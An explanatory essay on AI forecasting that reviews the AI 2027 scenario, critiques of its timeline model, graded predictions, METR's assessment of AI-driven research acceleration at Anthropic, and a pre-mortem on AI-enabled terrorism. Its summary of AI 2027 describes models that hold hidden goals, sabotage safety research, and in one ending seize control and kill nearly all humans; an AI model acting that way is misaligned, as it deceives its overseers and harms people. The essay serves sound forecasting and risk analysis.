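Near-term indicators may still leave most of the disagreement unresolved. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people with opposing views to find the questions that would change their minds most by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow that gap by about one percentage point.

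## AI 2027: a detailed scenario checked against measurements

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by five writers in April 2025, describes one way an AI catastrophe could happen, with dates and figures that readers can check. A panel's estimate can lack this detail, since its members can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% without agreeing on how it would happen. In the scenario, AI learns to do AI research, improves itself faster and faster, and far surpasses people at every mental task within about a year. The scenario is also a forecast, because the writers gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal.

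### The story and its central mechanism

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, retold the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that is especially good at programming. By early 2026, this AI makes the company's progress in software 1.5 times as fast as with human researchers alone. In early 2027, the AI comes close to automating all programming, and China steals it. Each model then helps to build one that is better at research, and this feedback loop produces superintelligence by about the end of 2027.

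Meanwhile, staff find signs that the models have goals of their own and may be sabotaging safety research. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to keep racing, and AI systems run almost everything by 2030 and kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, it votes to slow down, the company uses a few months to switch to a safer design, and humans survive with a good deal of luck.

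The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The title "AI 2027" suggests more confidence about the date than the writers had. In November 2025, they added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she sees an 80% chance that it won't arrive in 2027.

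### What a detailed story adds

A scenario can show how events affect one another. In AI 2027, the theft of the model leaves China only a few months behind, which makes the committee more reluctant to slow down when warning signs appear. No test of the model could predict the committee's vote. A scenario can also include dangers that nobody can yet measure, such as those from a superintelligent AI's goals. Lifland told AXRP that the team made themselves choose one set of goals, even though they gave it only a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

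The writers also tried for a while to find a happy ending in which humanity had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but every version needed governments to behave in ways they found unrealistic. This shows only what a few people found believable, but estimating a probability of catastrophe would not have revealed the problem.

The disadvantage of any detailed scenario is that each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Even if each of ten steps is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. Yet readers often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. AI 2027 is well written, which may make readers more prone to this mistake.

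Lifland accepts that a vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but he says a story can also be too cautious. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises.

The 35% also doesn't measure how plausible the central mechanism is. AI could speed up AI research even if China never stole a model and nobody leaked anything to a newspaper. A reader can check whether the scenario depends on a detail by removing it and seeing if the rest still works.

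### The model behind the date

The team published separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the date when AI would automate programming, and the speed of progress after that. The computing forecast went almost directly into the story. According to Lifland, the last two mostly explained the writers' reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

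The model for the date extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder". It gave considerable weight to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then even infinitely many doublings take only:

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

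The table compares this curve with a steady four-month doubling time, starting from a horizon of five hours.

| Horizon needed to automate programming | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 35 months | 24 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 41 months | 26 months |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, objected that the team had no strong evidence for the faster curve and that the curve was bound to break down within a few years. Neither that curve nor the exponential one fitted METR's past data well, and an early version of the model left out uncertainty about key inputs. titotal also thought the team had presented a simple model of about 300 lines of code as more rigorous than it was.

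Lifland checked titotal's critique for errors before it came out and had already updated the model, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The team replied that even a flawed model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available, because it shows their reasoning and gives others something to improve. By August 2026, they had accepted part of the criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon would be enough to automate programming, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

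titotal's criticism weakens the case for the date more than it weakens the case for the mechanism. If the writers had taken 2027 from the model, a faulty model would have left them with no reason for choosing that year. In fact it was close to what Kokotajlo, the lead author, already believed when they started writing in 2024. But this also means that the model gave the date little independent support.

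### How the first predictions turned out

In early 2026, the team compared its scenario with what had happened so far. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
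|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI 2027's clearest early error was its prediction for the software benchmark. The best score was 72% at the time of the prediction, and it rose by only about a fifth as much as predicted. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated progress, expecting a best score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

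The 65% pace depends on how the team combined its results. They averaged within categories and then across them, because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The result for time horizons also depends on which forecast they grade. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they first published, which contained an error.

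They then used the 65% to adjust the date. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence between January and December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication:

- Start: 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027
- End: 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The predictions for 2026 have had mixed results so far. In AI 2027, the leading company earns at a rate of $55 billion a year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, according to figures Todd collected, so the larger of the two was earning at least $50 billion. Time horizons are further behind. In a typical run of the team's model, AI can do three-week tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. If Naam's September estimate of 26.7 hours doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 58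 hours by then, less than half of three working weeks.

Political events have matched the scenario less closely. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that in AI 2027, China brings its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026. But in December 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing with one another.

### The 2021 forerunner

Kokotajlo had written a similar but shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that text generators would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then act as agents. It also predicted training runs costing more than $100 million. It put the largest run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which Nardo counts as correct.

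Some of the forecast's dates were too late, even though it sounded like science fiction. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the forecast had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beating humans at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

The predictions about society were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected a large surge in AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, including one for a coalition of Christians and Mormons. He has since said that he was basically wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion.

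Nardo attributes the difference to method: forecasters can extend trends in computing power or test scores, but they have no such trends for how voters will react to an AI accident or whether the US and China will negotiate. The record of the 2021 scenario supports this view, but it is a single case, and people remember that scenario partly because so much of it came true. Dozens of others from that period may have failed without anyone grading them.

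Events in the later parts of AI 2027 depend more on politics. If Nardo is right, the parts that matter most for whether humanity survives are also the ones its writers are least able to predict.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In late 2026, outsiders got their first good evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on clearly specified tasks, the company's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

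The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures in the table. The August indicator comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
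| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions. Most of the other analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better represents what the index can show. The lower figure for all companies could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores showed, which would make the recent rise look too steep. It could also mean that Anthropic trains its models less for benchmarks than its rivals do.

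METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. AI mostly helped people rather than working alone. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. METR reported that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life".

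Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and could disclose where it relied on hidden evidence, so its conclusion is more credible than a statement from Anthropic. But the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up is a judgement that the public has to take on trust. The estimate also applies to tasks with clear answers, not to the research judgement that models still lacked in METR's November tests.

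Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could look like a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old speed. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has a capability threshold for this danger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

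- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic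 acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

The first condition is hard to apply because it is a ratio, so it depends on how fast Anthropic was progressing before AI helped. METR warned that this earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the earlier rate was really 25% higher than the scores show, a measured ratio of 1.9 becomes about 1.5. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the data could support either "crossed" or "not crossed". The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to meet than a requirement for proof. That suits a warning sign, because waiting for proof would delay the warning.

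### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If methods normally supply a share f of progress, and AI makes them improve m times as fast while compute grows as before, then

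overall speed-up = 1 + f · (m − 1)

For overall progress to be twice as fast, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast if f is two-thirds, and 3 times as fast if f is one-half. Given the uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9 times the labour, and she raises this to about 10 because the easiest improvements have already been made. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

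Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster. This is weak support because they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Other measures of productivity have similar problems. Each engineer at Anthropic produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Anthropic also reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that employees were really doing four hours' work in one.

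Cotra's simplest extrapolation from the report leads to superintelligence within a year, if each gain in speed keeps producing the next.

### AI 2027 measured again

METR's report put the scenario in a new light. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, and that this was five months ahead of the story. The figure is close to what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of the increase in Anthropic's index:

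1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The 1.7-fold speedup covers all progress, including the part that comes from compute. By Cotra's formula, it corresponds to software progress about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. In AI 2027, AI makes software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, so reality would be ahead of the scenario.

This depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3, the low value that METR would not find surprising, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 and methods would be improving 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. In the scenario, progress passed that point in early 2026. The same report is therefore consistent with AI 2027 being several months too slow or most of a year too fast.

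The central estimate still surprised the writers, whose August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November. At 65% of the scenario's pace, November 2026 should have resembled about April 2026 in the scenario, but the measured speed-up matched the scenario's level for about April 2027.

Their expected dates had already moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August, he gave a 50% chance that AI would replace human researchers before 2029. By 10 November, all the team's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

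They reached this view through several methods, most of which pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of the same evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The method that gave the earliest date, February 2027, kept only the simulations from their old model that matched METR's speed estimate. Even in the most aggressive set, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that speed. A forecast from so few runs relies on the part of the model that is hardest to check, and the model had just made a large error.

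Sceptics will also be able to check the scenario against what happens. Lunt predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that by the end of that year AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing especially frightening would have happened. METR's report already casts doubt on the first prediction if AI that helps human researchers counts as self-improvement.

### Short timelines without runaway growth

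In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people had drawn from the assessment. Davidson considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second conclusion requires every step in a feedback loop to be strong enough. Better AI must provide more research labour, the extra labour must increase total research effort, and the extra effort must produce better AI. The first step now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second step could still fail, because a laboratory with a million AI researchers may have to leave most of their ideas untested if it has no spare chips. So far, compute has not prevented a twofold speed-up, which is evidence against the early bottleneck some economists expected, but a bottleneck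 may appear later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them without ever larger training runs.

An invented example shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, so a year of progress at the old rate takes six months. Each time that much progress is made, the speed changes by the same factor.

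| Change in speed after each step | First step | Second step | Third step | Five steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast again | 6 months | 4 months | 2.7 months | 16 months |
| No change | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| A fifth slower | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9.4 months | 49 months |

An analyst who has data only from the first step can't tell which row she is in. If she assumes the current speed will continue, her forecast may be far too slow or far too fast. The pattern in the top row can't continue indefinitely, because the steps get so short that infinitely many would fit into 18 months. Something, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to stop it before then.

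Even the middle row is not a neutral assumption. Cotra notes that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI has to multiply researchers' labour by an ever larger factor just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If that factor stopped growing at 10, progress would gradually slow.

Another reason for caution is that in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Anthropic may have been further along, or its slow earlier period may have exaggerated the change. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had called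 AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. He did not give a rate, so his remark doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Davidson adds that fully automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway loop, and doubts that society could handle that pace. Governments can therefore prepare for faster progress without knowing whether the top row is correct, though this matters far more for forecasting the date of superintelligence.

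### A story with predictions attached

Harvard's Belfer Center published a different kind of scenario on 15 October 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has happened and work out what could have led to it. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) look for specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They present two hypothetical attacks and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur.

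This separates the invented details from the claims the writers want tested. A critic can reject one of the nine explicit predictions without having to argue about invented details such as the terrorist. In AI 2027, readers have to work out which sentences are serious predictions and which are there to fill in the story. Lifland's team needed a long post to grade a few months of it.

The predictions concern how an attack would happen, so nobody can score them until one does. Years without an attack would not show whether the writers understood the danger. Even a single attack would provide little evidence. If each of the nine predictions had an independent 80% chance of being right, about seven would be correct on average, and the chance of all nine being correct would be only 13%. In practice, one unexpected choice by the attackers, such as using a stolen model instead of a public one, could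 make several predictions wrong together.

The pre-mortem may be useful long before then, because a developer can already look for the mistakes it describes. Correcting one could prevent the attack that would have tested the prediction.
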